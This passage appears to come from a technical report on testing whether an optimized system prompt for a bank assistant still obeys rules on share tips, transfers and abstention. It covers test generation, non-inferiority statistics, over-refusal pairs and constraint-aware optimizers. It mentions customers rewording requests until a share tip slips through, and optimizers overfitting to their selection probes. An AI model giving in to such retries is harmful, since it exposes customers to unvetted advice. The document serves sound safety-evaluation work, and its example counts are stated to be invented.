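| Constraint | Obeyed under p | Of these, broken under p' | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, share tips | 96 | 31 | 32% |
| R2, transfers | 99 | 22 | 22% |
| R3, no answer in the documents | 88 | 47 | 53% |
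| R4, interest-rate caveat | 94 | 38 | 40% |
| R5, word limit | 91 | 8 | 9% |
| Harmless questions | 90 | 1 | 1% |

R5 breaks this relation on 9% of the items that count, although its net regression was zero.

Conversations are harder to compare than single questions. If the assistant's first reply under p' differs from its reply under p, the customer's scripted second message may no longer make sense. The bank could start both runs from the same written history, just before the assistant has to decide whether to transfer the money. This makes the two replies directly comparable but misses failures earlier in the conversation. The bank could also use a second model to play the customer, as some of the tools in Zheng and colleagues' survey do, but then the customer's messages may differ between the runs as well as the prompt.

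### A changed request under the new prompt

The second relation keeps p' and changes the request in a way that should not lift the rule. For example, a customer might ask "Which shares should I buy?" or "If you had 1,000 euros for one company, which would it be?" If the assistant refuses the first, it must refuse the second. The same goes for transfers of 501 and 5,000 euros, because both are above R2's threshold.

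The bank could require only that if the assistant waits at 501 euros, it also waits at 5,000, or it could require the same treatment for both amounts. The table shows what each requirement detects when the customer has confirmed nothing.

| State of R2 under p' | At 501 euros | At 5,000 euros | "If it waits at 501, it waits at 5,000" | "Same treatment at both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Waits | Waits | Holds | Holds |
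| Threshold now 1,000 euros | Transfers | Waits | Holds | Broken |
| Lifted for large sums | Waits | Transfers | Broken | Broken |
| Gone | Transfers | Transfers | Holds | Holds |

Requiring the same treatment is better because it also detects a raised threshold, which the wording "Confirm large transfers" could plausibly cause. Neither version detects a missing rule, since the assistant is then consistently wrong. The first relation does detect it, because the assistant waited under p and no longer does.

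The bank can also run the second relation under both prompts and compare the failure rates. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) did this for successive versions of small text classifiers. The tool builds one set of input pairs, reuses it for every version, and counts only the pairs whose original input both versions classify correctly. In one case, retraining raised a classifier's accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of the 7,513 pairs on which extra spaces left the label unchanged fell from 69% to 45%.

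These classifiers are much simpler than a chat assistant, and Hossain and colleagues changed the models, not a prompt. Still, the case shows that a system can become less stable even as its score improves, and a bank should check for this after running an optimizer.

### The new prompt without the rule

The third relation tests whether a sentence that survived still does anything. The tester deletes the constraint from p' and reruns the tests. Violations should rise:

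v(c, p' without c, M, D) > v(c, p', M, D).

This is the removal test from the compaction experiments, and here it checks both the sentence and the tests. The counts below are invented and are again out of 100.

| Rule and tests | Broken under p' | Broken without the sentence | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| R5, requests to compare accounts | 9 | 64 | The sentence works |
| R2, now "Confirm large transfers" | 23 | 30 | The sentence has little effect left |
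| R3, questions the documents don't answer | 57 | 58 | The sentence is inert |
| R5, yes-or-no questions | 0 | 0 | The tests are too easy |

R3's sentence does nothing here, presumably because "Always give a definite answer" overrides it.

The tests in the last row could not have detected the loss of R5, because the assistant would never need 120 words to tell a customer whether the branch opens on Saturday. A developer who saw only the zero under p' would have taken it as evidence that the rewrite had preserved R5. Software testers use the same idea in mutation testing, where they plant faults in a program to see whether its tests fail.

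Two zeros can also mean that the model obeys the rule without being told, as Yang and colleagues found in many cases. The bank can check this with harder tests. If violations stay at zero there, the sentence may matter only when the bank changes its model. A broken grader would also produce two zeros. To rule that out, the bank can replace the rule with its opposite, such as "Always write at least 200 words", and check that the grader reports violations.

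Deletion can't test R1's referral to an adviser or R4, because p' no longer contains them.

### Where the tests come from

All three relations need inputs that put pressure on the rule. PromptPex, the rule extractor by Sharma and colleagues, also generates them:

1. A model reads the prompt and describes what counts as a valid input.
2. It extracts rules about the output.
3. It inverts each rule, so that the inverse describes a violation.
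4. It writes test inputs for every rule and every inverse, all within the description of valid inputs.
5. The model under test answers, and an LLM judge decides whether each answer complies with the prompt.

Inverting the rules leads to harder tests. One of Sharma and colleagues' prompts asks for a word's part of speech and allows only the tag in the answer. Inverting a rule led to a test with the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb, so the model may give two tags. The inverse of R3 would be "give an answer even when the documents contain none". A good test would be a question about the fee on an account that the documents describe in detail without mentioning a fee.

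Sharma and colleagues tried PromptPex on 22 prompts with gpt-oss and three much smaller models. For comparison, they asked GPT-5 to write varied, demanding tests directly from each prompt. PromptPex's tests produced more violations than these did on all four models. Tests from inverted rules produced more violations than tests from the rules themselves, and the difference was largest for gpt-oss, the strongest model. This is encouraging for testing capable models, which pass most easy tests.

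According to an LLM judge, an average of 89% of the extracted rules were in the prompt. Some of the rest filled gaps in the prompt, so a person at the bank should read the list before using it.

To check whether the extractor missed any rules, Sharma and colleagues rebuilt each prompt from a description of its task and the extracted rules, then compared how often models broke the requirements with the original and rebuilt prompts. Agreement was 96.8%, but they measured it with cosine similarity, which ignores the overall level of violations, so rates of 10% and 20% would perfectly match rates of 20% and 40%. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the extractor finds every rule.

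PromptPex also covers only part of what the bank needs. Its judge receives the output and the prompt but not the input, and the tool excludes multi-turn conversations and prompts that include retrieved documents. It can still test R5, as well as R1 and R4 if the bank phrases them as facts about a reply, such as "any reply that quotes a rate also warns that it may change". The bank would have to extend the tool for R2, which depends on what the customer confirmed earlier, and for R3, which depends on what the documents contain.

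### Why the tests must come from the seed prompt

If a developer runs the test generator on p', the tests can miss constraints that the rewrite removed or weakened. In the bank's case, the extractor would find no rule in p' about interest rates changing, so it would write no test for one. From "Confirm large transfers", it would probably write tests with transfers of 10,000 euros, and the assistant could pass them all while sending 600 euros without asking for confirmation.

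The rewrite can also affect grading, because PromptPex's judge decides whether an output complies with the prompt under test. If that prompt is p', and p' has dropped the caveat requirement, the judge will accept a reply that quotes a rate without the caveat. The bank should extract its rules from p and use the same tests and written rules for every candidate.

In *Self-Regression-Test*, Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in a related setting, where agents keep a library of skills (reusable instructions and code) and rewrite them after new tasks. A rewrite that helps with one task can make the skill fail at another. Their system gives each skill eight tests, which a model writes from the skill's past successes and failures. If a rewrite fails some of them, the system usually returns it for repair, up to three times.

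| Tests used during repair | Repaired versions that did worse on old tasks |
|---|---|
| Fixed before the rewrite | 9% |
| Written anew from past runs at each attempt | 13% |
| Written with the new version in view | 24% |

Tests written by someone who had seen the rewrite missed more than twice as many harmful versions as tests written by someone who had not. The result comes from task skills, not safety rules, but the reason should apply to both. A test writer who works from the new version tends to test what that version does.

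Fixed tests have a drawback too, because they don't cover anything added in p', such as a new instruction to ask every customer for a date of birth. The bank has to check these additions by reading them or by testing ordinary harmless requests.

### How many harmful edits such tests catch

Yi and colleagues also tested their system on 600 unseen edits. Half were harmful: 108 narrowed a skill to the latest task, 96 swapped a tool for one that only looked equivalent, and 96 removed a necessary step. The other half were harmless rewordings, bug fixes and equivalent replacements.

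The tests missed 11% of the harmful edits and wrongly rejected 8% of the harmless ones. Their F1 score, which combines the share of rejections that were justified with the share of harmful edits caught, was 0.90 out of a possible 1. If harmful and harmless edits were equally common, about one in nine accepted edits would be harmful.

The tests missed 14% of narrowed skills, the highest rate, and 8% of removed steps, the lowest. A weakened rule is more like a narrowed skill than a removed step, because both still work in the cases that come to mind first.

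The results also depended on what the tests checked: the final answer, the steps the agent took, or whether a known failure recurred. With tests of the final answer alone, the system missed 20% of harmful edits. For R2, a test that checked only the end of the conversation would pass even if the assistant sent the money before asking, because the right landlord would still have the right sum.

F1 fell to 0.85 on 150 natural edits, meaning edits that the agents had proposed themselves, 38% of which were harmful. A simpler method, in which a model checks each edit once against some past runs, scored 0.76. Real optimizers make natural edits, so 0.85 is the better guide for a bank, though even that figure comes from skills whose success a program or a judge could verify.

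The method did even worse on actions with lasting effects. Its F1 score was 0.74 when a skill's effects carried over from one call to the next, and 0.61 for actions that the agent could not undo. A bank transfer has both properties, so the bank should test R2 with a simulated transfer tool that records every call. Even then, it should expect to miss problems that depend on an account's history.

The tests also helped human reviewers. Eighteen graduate students in software engineering judged edits from the audit. They were right 54.8% of the time when they had only the changed text, little better than guessing, and 84.6% of the time when they also had the tests. With the tests, they took about a third less time per edit. A bank that plans to have someone read the differences between p and p' should give that person the test results too.

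### False alarms

A relation can fail even when the assistant did nothing wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off between relations so weak that they miss faults and relations so strong that they raise false alarms. If the bank's tests failed at the same rates as LLMORPH's, 1,000 tests would produce about 180 failures, about 70 of them false alarms.

In Cho and colleagues' sample, most false alarms came from the changed input. Under one relation, a spelling mistake should not change the answer, but the tool turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. The bank's tests can raise false alarms in the same way. If a model rewords "Which shares should I buy?" as "How do people choose shares?", the assistant is right to answer. The problem is harder to notice with R4. If asked what 1,000 euros would earn in a year, the assistant might reply "about 20 euros" without quoting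 a rate, so R4 may not apply.

The other main cause was that LLMORPH used an embedding model to compare free-form answers, and the model sometimes treated "unknown" and another way of declining to answer as different. The bank can avoid much of this by comparing verdicts on the constraint ("obeyed" or "broken") rather than the replies' wording.

Running the tests under both prompts should remove many of the remaining false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran failed tests until each had ten runs. Among false alarms caused by a bad input, 46% failed all ten times because the fault lay in the test. Such a test will probably fail under both p and p', so it won't count as a new failure. False alarms that occur only on some runs can still be counted as new failures.

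Tests can also preserve old mistakes. Yi and colleagues wrote tests that treated the faulty outputs of 60 skills as correct, then proposed the right fix for each. The tests blocked 31% of the fixes, which fell to 8% once the system could retire a test that contradicted a known right answer. The bank can reduce this risk by testing whether replies obey its rules instead of whether they match stored replies, because a better reply that obeys the rules still passes. Yi and colleagues also found that when skills had to reproduce stored outputs exactly, the pass rate was 97.2% on the inputs in the tests but 71.0% on unseen rewordings of them.

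### Pairs of forbidden and harmless requests

An assistant that refuses everything passes every test of R1, so the tester pairs each forbidden request with a harmless one that closely resembles it. For example, the tester might pair "Which of these two bank shares would you buy?" with "What do you charge for buying bank shares?" The assistant passes only if it refuses the first and answers the second.

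| Assistant's behaviour | Forbidden requests handled correctly | Harmless requests handled correctly | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything about shares | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers everything about shares | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Follows R1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This is a metamorphic relation in which the output has to change. Such relations were the second most common in Cho and colleagues' catalogue, after those in which the output has to stay the same. They raise false alarms when the change to the input is too small to matter. For example, "Which bank shares do your customers buy most?" is a poor harmless partner, because an honest answer could serve as a tip.

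The bank should also report the two halves separately, so that fewer refusals of harmless questions under p' don't hide the extra share tips.

For R2, the harmless partner is a transfer of 400 euros. An assistant that asks for confirmation of this transfer breaks no rule, because R2 does not forbid unnecessary confirmation requests. Customers may still find them tiresome, so the bank must decide before seeing the results whether to count them as faults.

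### Graders that share the task model's errors

Code can grade R5 by counting words and R2 by reading the log of a simulated transfer tool. Sharma and colleagues tried to replace their judge entirely with code, but this failed for open-ended text, where code could check only superficial features such as whether names were preserved. R1 and R3 therefore need an LLM judge or a person.

A judge can make the same mistakes as the model it grades. If the task model fails to recognize "many of our customers hold shares in X" as a share tip, a judge from the same model family may well miss it too, and the violation never appears in the results. PromptPex has a similar risk because its test writer and its judge both come from OpenAI.

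Yi and colleagues compared several sets of graders on their 600 edits. The agent itself ran on GPT-5.1.

| Graders | Harmful edits missed | Harmless edits rejected | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, one vote | 16% | 14% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1, five votes | 13% | 11% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, five votes | 12% | 10% | 83% |
| Three model families, five votes | 11% | 8% | 86% |

Extra votes from the same model helped, and votes from other model families helped a little more. The differences between the last three rows are small enough that chance could explain part of them.

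Which model wrote the tests made a clearer difference. Yi and colleagues scored the agent by adding its accuracy on old tasks to its accuracy on new ones. Without their system, the agent scored 110.0. It scored 119.9 with tests written by Claude Opus 4.7, but only 115.2 with tests written by GPT-5.1, the agent's own model, which is about half the gain. They repeated this with five agents and five test writers, and each agent did worst with tests from its own model.

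When a prompt has been optimized, the proposer model is a third possible source of shared errors. If the proposer softened R1 to "Avoid detailed investment advice unless asked directly" because it treated the two wordings as equivalent, it is a poor choice to write or grade the tests for R1. The bank would do better to use a model from a different family for both jobs, and to have a person grade a sample of the replies where the judges disagree and some where they all agree.

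## How much testing shows that a constraint survived

The bank's tests produce counts from a limited set of probes, which are test conversations that put pressure on a rule. The bank must infer from those counts the violation rate across all conversations to which the rule applies.

### "No significant difference"

Suppose a new rewrite does less damage to R1 than the earlier one. On 100 requests for share tips, it causes four new violations and one repair. McNemar's test, the standard way to compare such paired results, uses only the items whose verdict changed. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur 38% of the time (P = 0.38), so a tester would report no significant difference.

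That doesn't show R1 survived, because the same counts are compatible with the violation rate rising by more than 6 points. The mistake is common in medicine. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports on whether two treatments were equivalent. Of these, 59 claimed equivalence because a test had found no significant difference.

Small tests make the problem worse, because a bank could get "no significant difference" for almost any rewrite of a prompt by testing very little. In one comparison in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 18 flawed items under both prompts. The P-value was 1, the highest possible, but the 95% interval for the difference between the prompts ran from −18 to +18 percentage points.

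### Setting a margin in advance

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new prompt p' is worse than p by at least the margin e, and p' passes only if the results make that assumption implausible. The margin can't be zero because, as *Through the looking glass* explains, showing exact equivalence would take an infinite sample.

In practice, the tester calculates an upper 95% confidence bound on the net regression and checks that it is below e. With n items, b new violations and r repairs, the bound is approximately

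(b − r)/n + 1.645 × √(b + r − (b − r)²/n) / n.

The table applies both tests to invented counts, with a margin of 5 points.

| Items | New violations | Repairs | Net regression | P-value (McNemar) | Upper bound | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 | +3.0 | 0.38 | 6.6 | Not shown |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 6.6 | Not shown |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.3 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1 | +0.8 | 0.02 | 1.3 | Yes |

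The row with eight changes in each direction repeats the bank's earlier counts for R5. Those 100 items are too few to show that the true net regression is below 5 points. In the last row, p' is significantly worse than p but still passes because the loss is small compared with the margin. It would fail with a margin of 1 point.

The bank has to choose the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could calculate a bound of 6.6 points and then settle on a margin of 7. Han and Kim decided in advance that a check on constraints could lower accuracy by no more than one point. One run with the check ended 1.7 points more accurate but still failed, because the lower bound on the change in accuracy was −1.3 points.

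If p and p' are in fact equally safe, the number of items that gives p' an 80% chance of passing is roughly

n = 6.2 × d / e²,

where d is the share of items whose verdict changes in either direction. For R5, with d at 16% and e at 5 points, the bank needs about 400 items. For a rule with d at 2% and a margin of 1 point, it needs about 1,240. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

The bank should also compare each new version with the original seed prompt. If it reoptimizes every quarter and allows a 1-point loss against the previous version each time, R1 can get 4 points worse in a year without failing a test. Hamm and Zhang (2026) prove in *TAME* that comparing versions with a fixed starting point limits the total loss, however many updates follow.

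### Separating the rewrite from noise

The bank runs p twice to measure the noise floor. If the assistant breaks R5 on a random 9% of items in each run, the second run will show about 100 × 0.91 × 0.09 ≈ 8 new violations and as many repairs compared with the first. The R5 counts therefore match what the bank would expect if the rewrite had no effect.

On average, this kind of noise adds as many new violations as repairs, so it doesn't bias the net regression. But it widens the interval, so the bank needs more items. It can also make a zero margin unworkable. In three of Han and Kim's runs, the seed prompt itself failed a rule that allowed no net regression, by one or two items.

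How much results vary when the same prompt is rerun depends on the task. When Mitra and Mahmud retested an unchanged prompt on 42 instruction-following items, one outcome changed. Ten changed in a separate run with an edited prompt. Refusals can vary more. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B, a small, now old model, matched the majority of 20 replies for only 92.5% of prompts. With three replies per prompt, agreement rose to 95%.

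### When no violations appear

For R2, the bank hopes to see no violations under p'. If the true violation rate is v and the probes are independent, the chance of seeing none in n probes is (1 − v)^n. At a violation rate of 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 probes is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. If the bank sees none in 300 probes, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is therefore about 1%. In general, the bound after n probes with no violations is roughly 3/n.

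Each violation that does appear raises the number of probes needed:

| Violations seen | Probes for a bound of 1% | Probes for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

This calculation needs no results for p. If the violation rate under p' is at most 1%, it can't be more than 1 percentage point above the rate under p. So for a rule that the assistant almost never breaks, 300 probes with no violations can replace a paired test with more than a thousand items.

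If a bank has 20 constraints, and each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, at least one bound could well be wrong. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of constraints, which leaves 0.25% for each. Since 0.99^600 is about 0.24%, the bank needs about 600 clean probes per constraint, or 12,000 in total, to say with 95% confidence that all 20 rates are below 1%.

The bank doesn't need the correction if it deploys p' only when every constraint passes. A prompt with one bad rule then gets through only if that rule passes its test by luck, and with 300 probes the chance of that is already below 5%. The bank needs the larger number of probes if it relies on the results separately, for example by removing manual review for whichever rules pass.

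These numbers are small because clean results are informative. Hamm and Zhang's general guarantee also corrects for the number of categories, but it has to hold for any violation rates, so their formula would require about 37,000 probes per rule to estimate 20 rates under two prompts to within 1 percentage point.

### Picking a winner undoes the test

An optimizer produces many candidates, and a bank might naturally deploy one that passed all its probes. Suppose each of 20 candidates truly breaks R2 in 2% of relevant conversations. One candidate has a 0.98^100 ≈ 13% chance of getting through 100 probes without a violation. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

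1 − (1 − 0.13)^20 ≈ 94%.

So at least one candidate will almost certainly pass every probe in the bank, even though none is better than the others. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that the bias comes from using the same data to choose a prompt and to report its performance. Testing the chosen candidate on fresh probes removes this bias. The candidate would have only about a 0.2% chance of passing 300 new probes.

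The same thing happens to ordinary scores. In a simulation based on one GEPA run, *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* found that even if none of nine candidates were really better than the seed, the best one would typically score 2.6 points higher. In a SkillOpt run, the score used for selection rose from 0.620 to 0.776 while the score on new questions fell by 3.22 points.

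An optimizer can also fit its prompt to probes that it has seen. Hamm and Zhang measured how much the gain on the selection questions exceeded the gain on new ones. With 10 questions per category, the excess was 6.8 points when the model proposing edits could see the selection questions and 4.6 points when it could not. Hiding the questions removed only about a third of the excess, and the rest came from choosing among many prompts. With 40 questions per category, the excess was about 1 point either way. Mitra and Mahmud found a much larger effect from direct exposure. Accuracy on a legal test was 73.4% when they withheld the test questions from the optimizer and 95.3% when they supplied them.

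The bank therefore needs a set of final probes that plays no part in writing or choosing prompts. New wordings of old probes may not be different enough. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used 500 final test tasks that shared no topic with anything the optimizer had seen. The final set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If the bank rejects a prompt because of it, reruns the optimizer and tests the new prompt on the same probes, the 94% calculation applies to those attempts too.

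### Safety wording checked on new requests

In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) searched for better safety wording on one set of requests and checked it on another. They started with a one-sentence instruction telling Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to be helpful and honest and to refuse dangerous requests.

| | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
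|---|---|---|
| With the safety instruction | 13.81% | 19.59% |
| Without it | 26.53% | 11.59% |

The instruction roughly halved harmful compliance but added 8 points of over-refusal. A test with 100 probes would probably detect the loss of the whole instruction, which raises harmful compliance by almost 13 points, but it could easily miss a weakening that raises it by 2 or 3.

In one search, Dherin and colleagues looked for roughly readable text to add after the instruction. They screened 747 versions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with one reply to each. Sixty-five versions looked better than the original instruction on both measures. On 200 new requests, with five replies to each, only 31 of the 65 were still better on both.

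If none of the 65 had differed from the original, about a quarter (16) would have looked better on both measures again by luck. Some of the 31 improvements are therefore probably real, but the data can't show which. Only three of the 31 had a statistically significant gain, each on a single measure, and chance would produce about that many. The intervals also cover only the randomness in the model's replies to these requests, so they understate the uncertainty about other requests.

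Two other searches did better, with 10 of 11 candidates in each keeping their improvement. A search that started from a longer safety instruction did much worse. It produced 18 versions that had seemed to reduce over-refusal without increasing harmful compliance, but harmful compliance rose for 15 of them on new requests.

Dherin and colleagues optimized safety directly, so their results are weak evidence of how often an optimizer damages a rule it isn't scored on. But a developer who had stopped after the readable-text search and chosen one of the 65 prompts at random would have had only about an even chance of picking one that also did better on new requests.

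### What the probes cannot bound

If customers make 100,000 transfers above 500 euros a year, a 1% bound still allows up to 1,000 unconfirmed ones. The bound also applies only to the kinds of conversation that the probes represent. If one relevant conversation in 10,000 involves a customer who confirms a payment and then changes the payee, 300 probes drawn from ordinary traffic have about a 3% chance of including any such case. The bank can write probes for the rare situations it thinks of, but this gives a separate bound for each of those situations and doesn't cover any it misses.

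Customers can also change what they ask until something works. If the assistant gives a share tip in 1% of attempts, independently each time, a customer who tries 69 times has an even chance of getting at least one. This is easier when failures cluster on certain wordings, because a customer who finds one of those wordings could keep using it. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) sent 313 harmful prompts to a small Qwen model under a basic safety prompt, 25 times each. Failures made up 0.6% of the replies and all came from six prompts, which failed 31% of the time on average.

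Clustering also weakens the calculation of the bound, which assumes independent probes. Suppose the bank's 300 probes are 30 scenarios in ten wordings each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. They carry about as much information as

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

independent probes, so a clean run gives a bound of about 5%, not 1%. Even weak correlation matters in large groups. Han and Kim's study could detect only large effects because they allowed for a correlation of 0.05 among the results of each run. Adding scenarios helps more than adding wordings, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for data with this kind of clustering.

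A clean result can also come from another safeguard. If the bank's payment software blocks unconfirmed transfers, a test that checks only whether money moved will find no violations even after R2 is gone. Hamm and Zhang acknowledge that their method has this limitation.

Finally, the bound holds only for the task model that the bank tested. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies answers that were right under an old model and wrong under its successor. As its title indicates, no single signal reliably predicts which answers will change, so the bank should rerun all the probes after an update, not just those that seem likely to fail.

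Changing the judge model causes a similar problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared old and new versions of models that grade essays, and none of the five updates passed a preregistered test of equivalence. If the bank changes its judge, it should have the new judge regrade the stored replies from both p and p' before comparing the two sets.

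## Building the check into the optimizer

If the bank checks its prompt only after the optimizer has finished and the check fails, it has no new prompt to deploy. Five designs bring the check closer to the search. The optimizer can reject finished candidates that fail the check, penalize violations while it searches, treat safety as a second objective, or leave the text of the constraints unchanged. In the fifth design, code outside the prompt can enforce a rule however the optimizer rewords it.

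### A gate at selection

A selection gate leaves the search unchanged and tests the best candidates at the end. Han and Kim tried this on the runs described earlier. They re-evaluated the top three candidates from each run on 150 validation questions, plus 50 unanswerable ones for the two question-answering benchmarks. A candidate passed if it showed no net regression from the seed prompt on any unscored requirement. The gate returned the best passing candidate, or the seed prompt if none passed.

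On HotpotQA, the gate rejected all 21 optimized candidates and returned the seed prompt in all nine runs, so the whole gain in accuracy was lost. On SQuAD 2.0, it kept an optimized prompt in five of nine runs, and accuracy averaged 50% to 61%, depending on the optimizer, compared with 72% to 78% without the gate.

Many of the HotpotQA rejections probably came from the 200-token cap. These prompts did fail under the cap, so the gate correctly rejected them, but a gate that only accepts or rejects prompts can't show that raising the cap might help.

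The rule of zero regression was also too strict. As mentioned earlier, even the seed prompt failed it in three runs, because a model's verdicts vary a little from one run to the next. Suppose noise flips an average of one verdict per constraint between two runs, equally often in each direction. The second run then has about a 27% chance of showing a net loss on any one constraint. The bank has six entries on its list (five rules and the harmless questions), so an unchanged prompt would pass all six with probability

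(1 − 0.27)^6 ≈ 0.15.

Adding rules to the list makes this worse, and so does adding test items, because more items give more chances for a flip. Setting a margin in advance solves the problem if there are enough items to show that a candidate is within it.

A selection gate works with any optimizer, but it requires more calls to the task model. Re-evaluating three candidates on 200 questions takes 600 calls, and Han and Kim allowed each optimization run only 500. The gate also can't improve a candidate, so if the search has dropped R3 from every promising version, the gate can only return p.

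### A penalty and feedback inside the loop

Han and Kim's second gate ran during the search. Any reply that broke an applicable requirement scored zero, even if its answer was correct, and the optimizer received written feedback about the violation. The table shows the effect on HotpotQA with the 200-token cap.

| | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, no gate | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
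| Correct answers, in-loop gate | 47.4% | 18.6% | 37.7% |
| Format rule obeyed, no gate | 19.2% | 32.7% | 63.6% |
| Format rule obeyed, in-loop gate | 73.7% | 9.5% | 78.4% |

With GEPA and TextGrad, new violations fell by 28% to 69%, depending on the requirement. For most requirements, the reduction was smaller than the 50% Han and Kim had set as their criterion. Accuracy fell by 6 points with GEPA and 14 with TextGrad.

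MIPROv2 returned the seed prompt in all six of its gated runs on the two question-answering benchmarks. The seed prompt almost always broke the strict format rule, so it scored close to zero under the gate, and almost any prompt that fixed the format should have beaten it. MIPROv2 received the same feedback as the other optimizers, and Han and Kim did not find out why it adopted none of its candidates.

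The format rule itself seems to cause part of the accuracy loss. With the cap raised to 1,024 tokens, the gated prompts were still 7 points (GEPA) and 12 points (TextGrad) less accurate than the ungated ones. As the rule required, they also led the model to reason less often before answering. A bank should expect some constraints to reduce accuracy however well the optimizer handles them.

This gate treats every violation alike. At the bank, a correct reply of 125 words would score zero, just as an unconfirmed transfer would. The gate also protects only the rules that the training questions test. Han and Kim's training questions included no unanswerable questions, so the gate did nothing to make the optimizer preserve abstention. The bank would therefore have to add conversations about share tips and transfers to its training questions.

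### Safety as a second objective

*Survival of the Safest* (Sinha, Cui and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to optimize prompts for safety and accuracy together. Its optimizer, SoS, starts with many rewordings of a simple prompt. It revises them for one objective, using written feedback on failures, until the gain falls below a threshold, and then does the same for the other. It also combines pairs of prompts. At each stage, it keeps a prompt only if it scores best on one objective among prompts with about the same score on the other. It then ranks the remaining prompts by a weighted sum of the two scores. A run took about 12,000 model calls.

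How the search alternates between accuracy and safety greatly affects the results. On an animal classification task, finishing one objective before starting the other produced prompts that averaged 97% for accuracy and 79% for safety. Switching objectives at every step produced prompts that averaged 99% for accuracy and 5% for safety.

Accuracy and safety conflicted on the orthography task. Among the five prompts that SoS ranked highest, accuracy rose from 61% to 69% as safety fell from 93% to 79%. When the ranking counted only accuracy, the chosen prompt scored 71% on accuracy and 44% on safety.

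Sinha and colleagues also compared SoS with four optimizers that optimized only for accuracy. On orthography, the prompts from those four had safety scores of 30% to 63%. The main comparison gives no score for the starting prompt, which may have been just as unsafe, so these results don't show whether optimization made the prompts less safe. On the other two tasks in that comparison, one of the accuracy-only optimizers reached safety scores of 96% and 100%. The task model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old. The study also didn't measure over-refusal separately, and its instructions for judging failures counted a canned refusal as safe.

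### Why a weighted sum can sell a rule

Suppose the bank's optimizer has two candidates left, and the bank can tolerate share tips in at most 3% of relevant conversations.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Breaks R1 | Accuracy + compliance with R1 | Within the 3% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 2% | 0.74 + 0.98 = 1.72 | Yes |
| B | 80% | 7% | 0.80 + 0.93 = 1.73 | No |

B scores higher on the weighted sum because its 6-point lead in accuracy outweighs its 5 extra points of violations. Doubling the weight on compliance makes A win, by 2.70 to 2.66. But a third candidate with 85% accuracy that breaks R1 as often as B does would score 2.71 and beat A. Under any fixed weight, a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh additional violations, whereas a hard limit on violations rejects B however accurate it is.

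With a Pareto search, nobody has to choose a weight. The search drops a candidate only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. (GEPA's Pareto front instead compares candidates question by question.) *MAGE* (2026) uses accuracy, prompt length and a safety score as objectives. It found that three candidates per round differed too little for the Pareto search to help, but five were enough. In the bank's case, a Pareto search would keep both A and B, so somebody would still have to apply the 3% limit. A "multi-objective" optimizer may have no safety objective. *MOPrompt* (2025), for example, minimizes only errors and the number of tokens.

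*Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) treats finding the whole Pareto set and finding the best prompt that meets given limits as separate tasks. The bank needs the second. The methods need fewer evaluations because they use structure shared among the candidates, but the experiments covered only summarization.

*CAPO*, by researchers mostly at Microsoft, turns limits into weights that change during the search. It ranks prompts by

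score = accuracy − Σ λᵢ × (violation rateᵢ − limitᵢ),

with one weight λᵢ for each constraint i. After each round, λᵢ rises if the leading candidates exceed the limit and falls if they have room to spare. In the bank's example, let λ for R1 start at 1. Candidate A scores 0.74 + 0.01 = 0.75 and B scores 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76, so B leads. B exceeds the limit by 4 points, and with an invented step size of 10 the weight rises to 1 + 10 × 0.04 = 1.4. A now scores 0.754 and B 0.744, so A leads. The price of breaking R1 keeps rising for as long as the leading candidates break it too often.

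The experiments covered three customer-service domains and two task models, with limits on requests for a human agent, excess tool calls and prompt length. CAPO met every limit in all six combinations of domain and model. GEPA with a fixed, equally weighted score met them all in one combination, and MOPO, a Pareto method, did so in none. CAPO's best prompt within the limits was more accurate than the starting prompt in five combinations and 10 points less accurate in the sixth. The accuracies vary in steps of 2.5 or 5 points, which suggests only 20 to 40 tasks per domain, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of any gain.

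Another test, closer to the bank's problem, optimized accuracy on mathematics questions with limits of 5% on unsafe replies to harmful requests and 12% on refusals of harmless ones (over-refusal), along with two limits on form. The starting prompt exceeded the over-refusal limit, at 17.2%. Both versions of CAPO met all four limits, while GEPA's over-refusal rate was still 15.6%.

In one of the two versions, however, unsafe replies rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. The difference may be only three replies, but the design allows such a rise because the penalty doesn't grow as a prompt gets worse, provided the prompt stays under the limit. The bank therefore has to set a limit as strict as its actual requirement, and for R1 it may need a second limit on net regression from p.

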